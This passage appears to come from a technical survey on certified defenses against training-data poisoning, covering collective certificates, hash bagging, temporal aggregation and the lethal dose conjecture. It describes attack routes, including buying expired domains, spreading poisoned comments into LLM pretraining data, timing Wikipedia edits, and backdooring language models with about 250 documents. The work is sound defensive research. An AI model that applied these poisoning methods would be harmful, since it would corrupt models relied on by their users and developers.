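2*a*₁ + 2*a*₂ + *a*₄ + *a*₅ > 1.

The conditions for frog and deer are similar. With a budget of one, photo A changes only if *a*₁ or *a*₂ is 1, photo B only if *a*₄ or *a*₅ is 1, and photo C only if *a*₁ or *a*₃ is 1. The best attack corrupts model 1 and changes two predictions, those for photos A and C. The collective certificate therefore guarantees that at least one of the three predictions stays the same, while pointwise certificates guarantee none. With a budget of two, the attacker can change all three by corrupting models 1 and 4.

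The certificate guarantees that at least a certain number of predictions will survive, but not which ones. Photo B survives if the attacker corrupts model 1, while photos A and C survive if they corrupt model 4. To bound accuracy rather than the number of surviving predictions, the defender runs the same program on only the images the ensemble classifies correctly.

Chen and colleagues prove that the result is tight for a defender who knows only the subsets and the votes. As in deep partition aggregation, training has to be repeatable.

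### Solving it in pieces

The program is NP-hard, so the time to solve it exactly can grow exponentially with the number of test images. The defender can shrink it without weakening the certificate by leaving out every image that already has a pointwise certificate at the given attack size, because no attack of that size can change that image's prediction.

The other is to split the remaining images into groups, solve the program for each group, and add up the worst cases. The sum is a valid but looser bound, because it allows a different attack for each group. With one image per group, this reduces to the pointwise certificates.

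The guarantee depends on how the three photos are grouped. If A and B form one group and C the other, the attacker can change one prediction in each group, and the bound still guarantees that one prediction stays unchanged. If A and C are grouped together and B is alone, the attacker can change all three, so the bound no longer guarantees that any prediction stays unchanged.

Larger groups give better bounds in theory, but in practice the solver runs out of time. Chen and colleagues allowed it two seconds per image, after which it returned the best bound it had found. On CIFAR-10 with 50 models and an attack size of 10, the solver guaranteed an average of 10.7% of the predictions that lacked a pointwise certificate when it used groups of 75 images, but only 5.8% with groups of 200. The number of guaranteed predictions grew only logarithmically with solving time.

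The difficulty comes from the number of attacks to compare, which is smaller for some other classifiers. In *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models*, Lai, Xue and colleagues (2025) certify a classifier that learns from a handful of examples per class. An attack affects their bound only through the number of poisoned examples in each class, so they can check every possible division of the budget among the classes. This takes under seven seconds for 100 test images.

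### How much poison ordinary bagging can bear

In ordinary bagging, one training sample may belong to several subsamples, so the program needs one variable per training sample instead of one per model. The attacker chooses which samples to alter, and every model trained on at least one of them counts as corrupted. With 50,000 training images and 50 models, this raises the number of possible variable settings from 2^50 to 2^50,000.

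The program also shows a weakness in ordinary bagging. If more than half of the models each train on at least one sample from some set, an attacker who alters that set controls the majority vote on every input, even where the clean vote was unanimous. The size of the smallest such set therefore caps the size of attack that any certificate of this kind can cover.

For ordinary bagging, that set can be very small. Suppose 50 models each train on 1,000 images drawn at random from 50,000. Each image appears in one subsample on average, but about 20 images appear in six and a few appear in seven. Five well-chosen images can therefore reach 26 models, whereas an attacker would need 26 images if the models trained on 50 disjoint partitions. In general, if no sample reaches more than Γ of the *N* models, an attacker needs at least *N*/(2Γ) samples to reach a majority.

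In Chen and colleagues' experiments with 50 models on CIFAR-10, the deterministic certificates for ordinary bagging fell to zero at an attack size of five. Jia and colleagues' probabilistic certificate still covered 15% of the test images at that size. The two results are compatible because the probabilistic certificate requires random draws independent of the data, while the integer program used for the deterministic certificates allows for an attacker who can see which images each model uses.

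### Choosing the subsets by hash

Hash bagging keeps bagging's freedom to choose any number of models *N* and any subset size *m*, but limits how many models a sample can reach. It works as follows:

1. Compute *k* = ⌊*n*/*m*⌋, the number of disjoint subsets of size *m* that the *n* training samples can fill.
2. Use a first hash function to split the training set into *k* partitions, and train one model on each.
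3. If more models are needed, split the whole training set again with a second hash function, then a third, and stop once there are *N* subsets.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with six samples and three models that each need three samples. The first hash function splits the samples into two halves, one for each of the first two models. The second hash function splits the same six samples into two halves again, and the third model gets one of them.

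An inserted or removed sample affects at most one model per hash function, and an altered one at most two. The integer program therefore still has one variable per model, but the budget applies separately to the models that belong to each hash function. Gosch and colleagues give the corresponding rule for pointwise certificates. The prediction holds if the attack size, multiplied by the number of partitions that one poisoned object can reach, is within the usual radius.

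When *N* × *m* = *n*, one hash function is enough and hash bagging is the same as deep partition aggregation. When the subsets together hold fewer examples than the training set, some partitions go unused. When they hold more, the subsets overlap, and often only some of the last hash function's partitions are used. For example, 50 models with 1,500 images each need 75,000 images, but CIFAR-10 has only 50,000. The first hash function makes 33 partitions of about 1,515 images, and the other 17 models use partitions made by the second. One inserted image can then affect two of the 50 models, or 4% of the vote, although each model trains on only 3% of the data. With 33 models, it would affect one model, or 3% of the vote.

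Overlap between the models' training sets widens the certificates in finite aggregation, where a sample's bucket determines all the models that use it, but not in hash bagging. In hash bagging, an attacker can design an inserted sample so that each hash function sends it to a partition of the attacker's choice, and can pick one whose model votes for the winner each time. Chen and colleagues use an attack of this kind to prove that their program is tight.

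Experiments on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 60,000 small greyscale images of clothing, support this. With the subset size fixed at 1% of the training set, the number of guaranteed predictions rose up to 100 models, where the subsets cover the data exactly once, and then fell slightly. The benefit of hash bagging over disjoint partitions is therefore flexibility for a defender who has some other reason to want a particular *N* and *m*. Its benefit over ordinary bagging is much larger, and the two ensembles had roughly the same clean accuracy.

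### Measured gains

Chen and colleagues tested the collective certificate on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two tabular datasets, Bank and Electricity. Bank records whether customers accepted an offer in a telemarketing campaign, and Electricity records whether the price of power went up or down. Each has two classes and about 35,000 training samples, and their base models are support vector machines and Bayes classifiers instead of neural networks. All four test sets contain 10,000 samples.

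In the settings below, hash bagging produces disjoint partitions, so the pointwise column shows what deep partition aggregation certifies. The collective figures for the two image datasets come from solving the program in groups.

| Dataset | Models | Attack size | Correct predictions guaranteed, pointwise | Correct predictions guaranteed, collective | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
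| Bank | 20 | 2 | 74.03% | 74.64% | 0.61 |
| Electricity | 20 | 5 | 73.62% | 74.58% | 0.96 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 50 | 10 | 82.46% | 83.85% | 1.39 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 5 | 58.64% | 61.47% | 2.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 10 | 47.05% | 51.13% | 4.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 20 | 19.61% | 22.34% | 2.73 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 10 | 45.71% | 48.41% | 2.70 |

On CIFAR-10 with 50 models and an attack size of 10, the gain from the collective certificate is about as large as the best gain from finite aggregation on that dataset, and it requires no extra models. Finite aggregation enlarges the radius of individual images, whereas the collective certificate leaves every radius unchanged and counts more accurately how many predictions survive the attack.

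Without grouping, the solver guaranteed only 48.48% in that setting before it timed out. The true collective figure is therefore at least 51.13% and may be higher.

The collective certificate's advantage shrinks as the attack grows. On Bank with 20 models, the number of predictions an attacker could change was 29.7% lower with the collective certificate at an attack size of one, but only 4.6% lower at five. An attacker with a larger budget can choose from many more combinations of models, and one of them is likely to change most of the vulnerable predictions together.

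Ordinary bagging's program counts altered samples, and each altered sample uses two units of hash bagging's budget. The five alterations that left ordinary bagging with no guarantee on CIFAR-10 are therefore an attack of size 10 for hash bagging, which still guarantees 51.13%.

### One target or many

The right certificate depends on what the attacker wants. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) gives the example of a loan applicant who poisons the training data so that the model approves their own loan. This attacker can use all of the poisoned data to change one prediction, so the bank needs the pointwise radius for that application. A guarantee that at least half of all decisions would survive an attack does not ensure that this decision would.

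A competitor who wants to make a spam filter useless must cause many errors with one poisoned training set, so the collective certificate is the relevant one. Pointwise certificates remain valid against this attacker, but they overstate the damage it could do.

Chen and colleagues consider the collective view more practical, since most research on poisoning measures how many predictions an attack changes. They also note that the pointwise certificate is the collective certificate for a test set with a single sample. A defender using the collective certificate must decide which predictions to count together. Chen and colleagues suggest counting the whole batch if the model classifies many images at once, and otherwise all the predictions it has made so far. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) adapts the program to language models,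 where the defender counts prompts instead of images.

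## Temporal aggregation: splitting the data by date

Pointwise and collective certificates both assume a limit on the number of poisoned samples, but someone who can post one poisoned item online can often post thousands. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found that an attacker could have spent $60 on expired domain names and controlled about 40,000 (0.01%) of the roughly 400 million captioned web images listed in LAION-400M. Certifying a prediction against that many poisoned samples with disjoint partitions would take at least 80,000 base models.

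Text is exposed too. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated an attacker who posts comments on other people's web pages. Of every 10,000 crawled pages, about 340 had comments, and about 13 would have carried the attacker's text through extraction and filtering into a language model's training data. In earlier work they cite, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor. To get 250 through, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, which automated commenting makes feasible.

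*Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) instead assumes that the attacker can insert and remove any number of samples, but only during a limited time.

### Earliness and duration

Every sample has a birth date, the time at which it became available for collection. Wang and Feizi count time in whole periods, such as months, and measure an attack in two ways:

- Earliness is how long before the end of data collection the attack began: *t*(end) − *t*(first) + 1.
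- Duration is how long the attack lasted: *t*(last) − *t*(first) + 1.

Here *t*(first) and *t*(last) are the earliest and latest birth dates among the samples that the attacker inserted or removed. If data collection ends in December and the poisoned samples date from August to October, the earliness is five months and the duration is three months.

The guarantees depend on attackers being unable to set birth dates directly, so that every poisoned sample has a date from when the attacker was active. Attackers can still choose when to post. They can also block someone else's upload and post it themselves later, which counts as a removal and an insertion.

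### One new model per period

At the end of each period, the defender trains one base model on the data from the last *b* periods. The *k* most recent models then vote, and the class with the most votes is the prediction. For example, with monthly periods, *b* = 2 and *k* = 5, the newest model uses data from the last two months, and the oldest uses data from the fifth and sixth most recent months. As in deep partition aggregation, training must be repeatable.

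Splitting the data by date suits a service that updates its model regularly, because the defender trains only one model per update and reuses the others. Under a hash-based split, each month's new data would spread over all the partitions, and the defender would have to retrain every model.

### Attacks that began recently

Suppose the attack began within the last *τ* periods. Older models finished training before it started, so only the latest *τ* models can be affected by poisoned data. In the worst case, all of them vote for the same rival class.

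Let *O*(*c*) be the number of votes for class *c* among the other *k* − *τ* models. The prediction *c* is safe if, for every rival *c*′,

*O*(*c*) ≥ *O*(*c*′) + *τ* + **1**(*c*′ < *c*),

where the last term again accounts for ties. The condition does not depend on *b*, because a model that looks further back still cannot see the future.

With 24 monthly models, an attack that began within the last six months can affect only the six newest. In this example, 14 of the 18 older models vote for the predicted label, three for the runner-up and one for another class. If the runner-up wins ties, the condition is 14 ≥ 3 + 6 + 1, so the prediction stands. It would also stand if the attack had begun eight months ago. In the worst case, the two additional models it could affect both voted for the label, so the condition becomes 12 ≥ 3 + 8 + 1.

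A vote of 24 models cannot certify much more than that. Even if all the models agree, the guarantee covers at most 11 months, or 12 if ties go to the original winner.

### Attacks of limited length

An attack may also have ended long ago. A sample from one period enters the training data of *b* consecutive models, so an attack that lasts *τ* periods can reach at most *τ* + *b* − 1 consecutive models. The defender doesn't know where this block of models begins, so they must check every possible position. For each position, the winner's votes outside the block must at least equal the sum of the rival's votes outside it, *τ* + *b* − 1, and the tie term.

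In the example, suppose that five of the six latest models also vote for the label and one votes for the runner-up, for totals of 19 and 4. With *b* = 1, a seven-month attack reaches seven models. In the worst case, all seven had voted for the label, which leaves it 12 votes. Since 12 ≥ 4 + 7 + 1, no seven-month attack can change the prediction. With *b* = 3 and the same votes, a five-month attack would reach seven models, so the guarantee would fall from seven months to five.

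Like the certificates that count samples, both theorems also hold when the training data is already poisoned.

A slow attacker is harder to stop than a fast one. With *b* = 1, thirteen poisoned samples, one a month, reach thirteen of the 24 models and might overturn even a unanimous vote. Wang and Feizi point out that the ensemble still has the usual certificate against a limited number of poisoned samples, provided *b* is small. A defender can therefore rely on a limit on either the attacker's samples or the attacker's time, whichever is more likely to hold.

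### Six years of headlines

Wang and Feizi evaluated the method on 191,939 headlines that the news site HuffPost published over the 71 months from February 2012 to December 2017. The task was to predict which of 41 categories a headline belongs to. They tested on the 91,329 headlines from the last 35 months, classifying each month's headlines with models trained only on earlier months.

Each base model is a linear classifier on features from RoBERTa, a pretrained language model. The models share these features, so RoBERTa processes each headline only once, which reduces the computation needed for voting. But RoBERTa dates from 2019, after the last headline, and the certificate does not cover poison in RoBERTa's training data.

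The baseline, a single classifier trained on the latest month, labeled 54.09% of the test headlines correctly. Temporal aggregation, using 24 models trained on one month each, was only slightly less accurate. It certified correct predictions for a sizable share of the headlines, relative to the baseline, against attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months beforehand or lasted up to 6 to 9 months. HuffPost published about 2,700 of these headlines a month on average, so an attacker active for eight months could have replaced more than 21,000 of them and added any number of new ones.

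### When the data drifts

More training data usually makes a base model more accurate, but here it also means using older data. The table shows the accuracy of a single classifier trained on the latest months.

| Category | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 54.09% | 53.77% | 53.47% | 53.15% |
| World news | 59.00% | 46.59% | 36.79% | 25.56% |
| Politics | 62.13% | 57.52% | 55.36% | 53.96% |
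| Travel | 52.30% | 56.65% | 59.46% | 62.26% |
| College | 42.30% | 49.30% | 51.68% | 57.28% |

Training on twelve times as much data made the classifier slightly worse overall. The extra data improved accuracy on travel and college headlines but reduced accuracy on world news by more than half. The best choice on this benchmark was therefore *b* = 1, which also gives the longest certified durations. On data that changes more slowly, a defender might have to give up some certified duration to gain accuracy.

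Adding voting models lets the certificates cover longer attacks, but the added models are trained on older data. In Wang and Feizi's experiments, going up to 24 models reduced accuracy only slightly. The loss is uneven across categories because most of them were active in only some of the months. If an editor introduced a category six months ago, the 18 older models have no examples of it. The certificate against a six-month attack relies entirely on those 18 models, so it cannot protect a headline in the new category, even if the recent models all classify it correctly.

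### Hash, order, date or source

The way a defender divides the data determines which attacks the vote can withstand.

| Split by | What the defender relies on | What the guarantee limits | How an attacker can exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the content | A hash that treats each sample separately | Number of inserted and removed samples | Post many samples |
| Position in sorted order | Content that no attacker can add, remove or alter | Number of flipped labels | Insert one sample, which shifts those behind it |
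| Date | Dates that no attacker can set | When the attack began, or how long it lasted | Attack slowly, or backdate samples |
| Source | Identities that no attacker can fake or multiply | Number of malicious sources | Open many accounts |

Splitting by hash requires the least trust. It also gives every model a similar mix of data, whereas models trained on data from different dates or sources may disagree even without an attack, which narrows the vote margin.

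Splitting by source, for example by user, protects against one person who posts thousands of samples under one name. *The poison of dimensionality* (2024) recommends isolating each source's data. It uses a rule that resists outliers to combine the gradients, which are the adjustments that each source's data would make to a shared model. This produces one model instead of several that vote, so the theorems for ensembles don't apply. The paper also notes that data from honest sources often follow different distributions, especially in language models and recommendation systems, so an unusual source is not necessarily malicious.

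Researchers have since split language-model training data by date for a purpose unrelated to poisoning. In *TiMoE*, Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained six 480-million-parameter models on separate two-year slices of web text from 2013 to 2024. For a question about a given year, they switch off every model trained on later data and mix the predictions of the rest, which keeps later information out of the answer.

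The separation reduced average accuracy across eight general benchmarks, from 52.5% for one model trained on all the text to 49.6% for the best mixtures. If the six models have equal weight, poison in one slice can change the probability of the next word by at most one sixth, so a certificate might be possible. The learned versions are less isolated because the same training run sets the weights for all periods.

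### Can the dates be trusted?

Wang and Feizi suggest three kinds of birth date: a company's record of when its users created the data, the publication date on a website, and the time the collector first saw the sample.

Publication dates are reliable only if someone other than the attacker controls them. A HuffPost contributor who submits a poisoned headline can't choose its date, but the owner of a website can display any date. Hapgood's *fooled by recency hoaxers increment dates on fake stories* (2016) shows archived copies of a hoax about paid protesters dated 24 March, then 16 June, 11 September and 11 November. That site moved the date forward to make the story look recent, but moving it back is just as easy. In one afternoon, an attacker could publish poison under dates from 24 different months and reach all 24 models, which would make both guarantees worthless.

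Dating each sample by when the collector first saw it prevents backdating, provided the collector keeps a copy of the sample and not just its web address. Datasets such as LAION-400M list image addresses, and each user downloads the images later. Anyone who buys an expired domain can replace images that were listed years earlier, and the poisoned images keep the old date.

Carlini and colleagues propose storing a cryptographic hash of each image so that users can discard any image that has changed. This stops the attack but also discards many harmless images, because resizing or re-encoding an image changes its hash. Of the 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes.

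The date a sample was first seen can also be later than the date it appeared. This doesn't affect the earliness guarantee, which only requires that no poisoned sample be dated before the attack began, but it can break the duration guarantee, which also requires that none be dated after the attack ended. If an attacker posts comments on thousands of pages in one week and a crawler finds those pages over the following year, the poisoned samples will have dates spread across that year and can reach twelve monthly models.

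Crawl dates have the same problem, because old pages keep reappearing in later crawls. *Dated Data* (2024) reports that a 2023 release of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, contains many versions of Wikipedia articles going back to 2016. Faro and colleagues sorted their text by crawl date and acknowledge that each slice may include older material. The older material was harmless for their purpose, which, like the earliness guarantee, required only that nothing appear too early.

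Wikipedia comes closer to meeting the assumption because it records the exact time of every edit. It is also open to a kind of attack that temporal aggregation handles well. Training sets use periodic snapshots of Wikipedia, and an attacker can predict when the snapshot will reach each article and make malicious edits just beforehand, so that editors have no time to revert them. Carlini and colleagues estimate that such edits could have entered 6.5% of English articles in a snapshot, ignoring defenses such as edit limits and bans. A certificate that counts samples would be useless against so many edits. With 24 monthly models, the attacker would have to repeat the attack for about a year to overturn a unanimous vote, which gives editors time to notice.

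### Attackers who watch the model learn

A long attack gives the attacker time to observe the deployed model and adjust the poison. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) describes Wang and Feizi's setting as the closest to its own, but notes that the attacker in that setting poisons the data in one step and does not react to the learning process.

Wang and Feizi's theorems cover any poisoned samples within the time limit, including those an attacker chose after watching the model. They don't account for the attack's effect on honest users. If a poisoned recommendation system changes what people click on, the training data collected from those clicks also differs from what it would have been without the attack, and these changes may continue after the attacker has stopped.

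Bose and colleagues certify a single model that updates after every sample. At each step, the sample comes from the attacker with fixed probability *ε*. The attacker knows the model's entire history and can choose any sample within a given range. The certificate is an upper bound on the model's long-run average loss.

To derive it, they assign a score *λ*(*θ*) to every possible setting *θ* of the model's parameters. Once the process has settled into a steady state, the average score no longer changes, so adding the expected change in score at each step leaves the long-run average loss the same. That average cannot exceed the largest possible value of

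loss(*θ*) + expected *λ*(next *θ*) − *λ*(*θ*)

over all parameter settings and all samples the attacker may choose. Every choice of *λ* gives a valid bound, and the defender searches for one that makes it small. For quadratic scores, Bose and colleagues turn this search into a convex optimisation problem, which standard software can solve.

Bose and colleagues demonstrate the method on estimating an average and on linear classifiers, including one that rates the helpfulness of chatbot answers from features supplied by a pretrained language model. In image tests with 1% to 5% of the samples poisoned, the attacks they tried caused losses below the certified bounds. The bounds do not cover individual predictions, and Bose and colleagues leave deep networks to future work. Temporal aggregation already works with deep networks because its proof treats each base model as a black box.

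## How many partitions a training set can bear

A defender who splits the data by hash is free to choose *k*. For a training set of *N* samples, the certified radius is approximately

*r*(*x*) ≈ (*k*/2) × Δ(*x*, *N*/*k*).

Here Δ is the vote margin as a share of all votes. It depends on the input and on *N*/*k*, the number of samples per model. Raising *k* increases the first factor and usually reduces the second.

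In the fifty-vote example, cat led dog by 42% of the votes, which gave a radius of 10. With 250 partitions, the radius would be larger only if cat still led by at least 22 votes, or 8.8%. It might not, because each model would be trained on a fifth as much data.

### Why the best number depends on the budget

To certify an image against *s* poisoned samples with *k* partitions, the correct class must lead by about 2*s*/*k* of the votes. With 50 partitions, the required lead is 20% for five poisoned samples and 80% for twenty, and no lead is enough for more than 25. With 250 partitions, the required leads for five and twenty samples are 4% and 16%.

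When the attack is small, most correctly classified images meet either ensemble's requirement, so the ensemble with fewer partitions usually certifies more images because its clean accuracy is higher. As the attack grows towards *k*/2, the largest size the smaller ensemble can certify against, the larger ensemble overtakes it despite its lower accuracy.

On CIFAR-10, the certified accuracy curves for 50 and 250 partitions cross somewhere between five and twenty poisoned samples. At five, Chen and colleagues certified 58.6% of the test images with 50 partitions, while Levine and Feizi certified about 50% with 250. At twenty, certified accuracy was 19.6% with 50 partitions and, in the experiments on finite aggregation, 34.0% with 250.

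A defender therefore needs some idea of the likely attack size before choosing *k*. The choice must not depend on the training data, because poisoned samples could then change *k* and therefore every partition. Fewer, larger partitions sometimes give better results when the certificate also accounts for how much poison each model can withstand.

### The measurements of 2020

Levine and Feizi tested several values of *k* on each dataset. The last column shows the lead needed for the median radius, which half the test images reach.

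| Dataset | *k* | Images per model | Base model accuracy | Ensemble accuracy | Median radius | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 | 75% |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 | 34% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 | 36% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 | 4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.20% | 44.52% | none | none |
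| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 | 80% |
| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 | 8% |

On MNIST, going from 1,200 to 3,000 partitions multiplied the number of votes by 2.5 and divided the lead, as a share of the votes, by 2.2, so the median radius rose by 14%. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 to 250 partitions multiplied the votes by five but divided the lead by nine, so the radius fell. With 1,000 partitions there is no median radius, because the ensemble misclassified more than half the images even without an attack. On GTSRB, the radius fell when the number of partitions only doubled, from 50 to 100, which left each model about nine images per type of sign.

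### Strong votes from weak models

A plurality vote can be accurate even when the individual models are not. If each of the 3,000 MNIST models had a 49.54% chance of classifying any given image correctly, and its errors were spread evenly over the other nine digits, the correct digit would get about 1,486 votes and each of the others about 168. If the models' errors were also independent, the vote would almost never pick the wrong digit.

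By the same calculation, 1,000 CIFAR-10 models with an accuracy of 23.2% would give the correct class about 232 votes and each other class about 85. Chance variation in the gap is only about 17 votes, so this ensemble should almost never fail either, but it failed on 55% of the images.

The calculation goes wrong because some images are much harder than others, and models trained on different photographs still make the same mistakes. Voting removes only the errors that vary from model to model. If most models misclassify a particular cat as a frog, adding more votes makes the wrong answer more certain.

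The two datasets also differ in how much a model learns from few examples. Models trained on fifty images each reached 77% accuracy on MNIST and 23% on CIFAR-10, where random guessing gives 10%. The digits are centred and uniform in size, so a handful of examples shows most of what distinguishes a three from an eight. Photographs of cats vary in pose, background and lighting, and five of them show little of that variety.

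Wang and Feizi estimate that the number of base models a dataset can support without losing accuracy is roughly its size divided by the number of samples the base learner needs. They tested this estimate on ImageNet, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, which has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. If a learner needs 80,000 of these images to reach an acceptable accuracy, the dataset can support about 16 models.

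Training time need not rise with *k*. Wang and Feizi divided the width of each network by √*k*, because computation grows roughly with the square of the width. Training 16 narrow networks took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for a single wide one. Classifying the 50,000 validation images took longer, 78 seconds instead of 14.

### The lethal dose conjecture

The same ratio appears in the lethal dose conjecture, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2022. They conjectured that if a task takes at least *n* clean samples to learn, no defense can tolerate more than a constant multiple of *N*/*n* poisoned samples in a training set of *N*.

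The formal version concerns a single input *x* and its most likely label *y*. Let *n* be the smallest number of clean samples that lets some learner predict *y* with at least a fixed probability, say 90%. Then for any learner, an attacker who knows the data distribution can make it predict *y* no more often than random guessing would, by inserting and removing at most a constant times *N*/*n* samples on average.

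If *N*/*n* of the *N* samples are poisoned, a random selection of *n* contains one poisoned sample on average. Intuitively, a learner that needs *n* samples then has trouble finding enough clean ones.

Wang and colleagues state the conjecture for single inputs because some inputs are harder to classify than others. A model needs fewer examples to recognize a handwritten 1 than an 8, so its prediction on the 1 should also withstand more poisoned examples. They also exclude learners that ignore the training data, since poisoning can't change the output of a program that always answers "cat".

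### A case with a proof

Suppose a perfect feature extractor has sorted all images into *C* groups, one per class, and the learner only has to find each group's name. Each training sample shows a randomly chosen group with its correct name. Wang and colleagues call this task bijection uncovering. They consider only learners that treat all names alike, so that swapping "cat" and "dog" throughout the training data also swaps them in the predictions.

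A learner can name the cat group with certainty if it has seen that group, or if it has seen all the others and can infer the last name by elimination. Otherwise at least two names are missing, and it can't do better than even odds. This limits its accuracy after *n* clean samples to at most

1 − ½ (1 − 2/*C*)^*n*.

With 100 groups, an accuracy of 90% therefore takes at least 80 samples.

The attacker looks for a wrong name that the learner rarely assigns to the cat group. If the learner beats random guessing, at least one wrong name has a probability of at most 1/*C*. Suppose that name is "dog". The attacker swaps "cat" and "dog" throughout the training set, and the learner then outputs "cat" for the cat group only as often as it previously output "dog". This changes 2*N*/*C* labels on average, or 200 out of 10,000 with 100 groups. Measuring by symmetric difference doubles the count, which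 changes only the constant.

The argument also requires that *n* not be much larger than *C*, but the published lemma gives only a lower bound on *n*. A simple learner that memorizes the names it has seen and guesses the rest gives an upper bound. With 100 groups, it reaches 90% accuracy by 230 samples, so *n* lies between 80 and 230, and *N*/*n* between 43 and 125. The attack on 200 labels is a small multiple of *N*/*n*, as the conjecture requires.

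Wang and colleagues also consider the opposite extreme, where the labels of different inputs are unrelated and a learner can only memorize them. In that case, the attacker removes every copy of the target input.

### What the conjecture would mean for partition voting

Suppose a defender has the most data-efficient learner for a task and uses it to train *N*/*n* base models on *n* samples each. If the correct class leads by a fixed share Δ of the votes, the certified radius is about Δ*N*/(2*n*). Under the conjecture, no defense can certify a radius larger than a constant times *N*/*n*, so Wang and colleagues conclude that deep partition aggregation and finite aggregation are optimal up to a constant factor.

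The improvements in the previous sections affect only that constant. Finite aggregation, the run-off and averaging several models per partition all raise the radius without changing how it grows with *N*. The conclusion also depends on having the most data-efficient learner, and nobody knows what that is for photographs. Wang and colleagues' experiments with better base learners showed that the networks of 2020 were far from the most data-efficient possible.

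Extra data does not make ordinary training more tolerant of poisoning in the way the formula predicts for voting. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Davies and Gal, 2025) reports that as few as 250 documents could backdoor language models regardless of how much data they were trained on.

Experiments on linear classifiers fit the broader idea that easier tasks tolerate more poison. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023), the best attacks raised a support vector machine's error by 2.4 percentage points on the digits 1 and 7, whose classes are far apart relative to their spread. The increase was 31.9 points on the Enron emails, whose classes overlap much more. These results cover only known attacks on one family of models, so they cannot confirm a limit on all defenses.

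### Proved limits when the labels are clean

Learning theorists have proved theorems about the same question. Gao and colleagues distinguished between a poisoned share of the training data that shrinks towards zero and one that stays constant, but did not work out how much error a given share causes.

Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) studied two-class problems in which some rule in a known class makes no errors. In *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, they showed that the smallest error any learner can guarantee against a targeted attacker is on the order of *dη*, where *η* is the share of samples the attacker may replace and *d* is the VC dimension of the class. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the rules in the class can label in every possible combination. For straight lines that divide a plane, it is 3.

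A vote among models trained on disjoint blocks achieves this. The defender cuts the training set into about 7*ηN* blocks, so the attacker can affect at most one seventh of the models. An attack can succeed only if at least 5/14 of the clean models were already wrong on the input. The share of such inputs is at most 14/5 times the models' average error. For blocks of this size, that average error is on the order of *dη*.

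Hanneke and colleagues' rule gives fewer partitions than Gao and colleagues' construction. For a million samples and 100 replacements, Gao and colleagues used 10,000 models with 100 samples each, while the rule gives 700 models with about 1,400 samples each. The attacker can reach 14% of the models instead of 1%, but each model has 14 times as much data. Under this rule, the right number of partitions is proportional to the size of the attack and doesn't depend on the size of the dataset.

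The theorem agrees with the lethal dose conjecture in the worst case. Without poison, reaching an error of *ε* takes a number of samples *n* on the order of *d*/*ε*. With poison, the same error is possible as long as *η* is at most on the order of *ε*/*d*, or 1/*n*, so the number of tolerable poisoned samples, *ηN*, is on the order of *N*/*n*. But the theorem is about the average error on the hardest distribution for a class of rules, whereas the conjecture is about every task and input.

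### Noisy labels and the role of chance

Real labels are often uncertain, so even the best rule makes errors. Hanneke and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a learner that sees *N* coin tosses and predicts one more. The attacker knows how that last toss will land and may alter some of the *N* tosses before the learner sees them.

Suppose the coin is fair and the learner predicts whichever side came up more often in 10,000 tosses. The number of heads is usually within 100 of 5,000, so altering about 1% of the tosses can usually reverse the majority. The learner is then wrong almost every time, while the best rule would be wrong only half the time. Hanneke and colleagues prove that for any deterministic learner, there is a distribution on which the attacker can force an error at least twice that of the best rule.

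Partition voting with repeatable training is deterministic, so the result applies to it. The certificates remain valid because an input this uncertain gets a narrow vote margin and therefore a certified radius near zero.

A learner can do better by picking 100 of the tosses at random and following their majority. Poisoning 1% of all the tosses then alters only one of the selected tosses on average, and that toss can change the prediction only when the selection is almost tied, which happens about 8% of the time. The prediction has to come from a single random selection, because a vote over many selections would nearly always agree with the majority of all the tosses and would have the same weakness.

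Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, extend this to any class of rules with a finite VC dimension *d*. Their learner picks a rule at random, with a probability that falls exponentially with the rule's training error. Altering a share *η* of the samples changes each rule's training error by at most *η*, so the probabilities shift only a little. The learner's error exceeds that of the best rule by at most about √(*dη*), and no learner can guarantee a much smaller gap. They also prove that a learner can keep the same guarantee when the attacker sees its random numbers in advance.

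Without poison, the excess error is on the order of √(*d*/*n*). Equating the two gives *η* ≈ 1/*n*, so in the worst case the tolerable number of poisoned samples is again about *N*/*n*.

### Where the conjecture breaks down

Wang and Feizi still described the lethal dose conjecture as a conjecture in 2023, and nobody appears to have published a general proof or refutation since. However, the coin example shows that it cannot hold with the same constant for every task.

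For a coin that lands heads 51% of the time, finding the more likely side with 90% confidence takes about *n* = 4,100 clean tosses. With *N* = 1,000,000 tosses, *N*/*n* is about 240. But about 510,000 of those tosses are heads and 490,000 are tails, so an attacker has to alter about 10,000 of them to reverse the majority, which is about 40 times *N*/*n*. For a coin that lands heads 50.1% of the time, the factor is about 400, and it grows as the coin gets closer to fair. The worst-case theorems avoid this problem because they let the coin's bias depend on the learner and the attack size.

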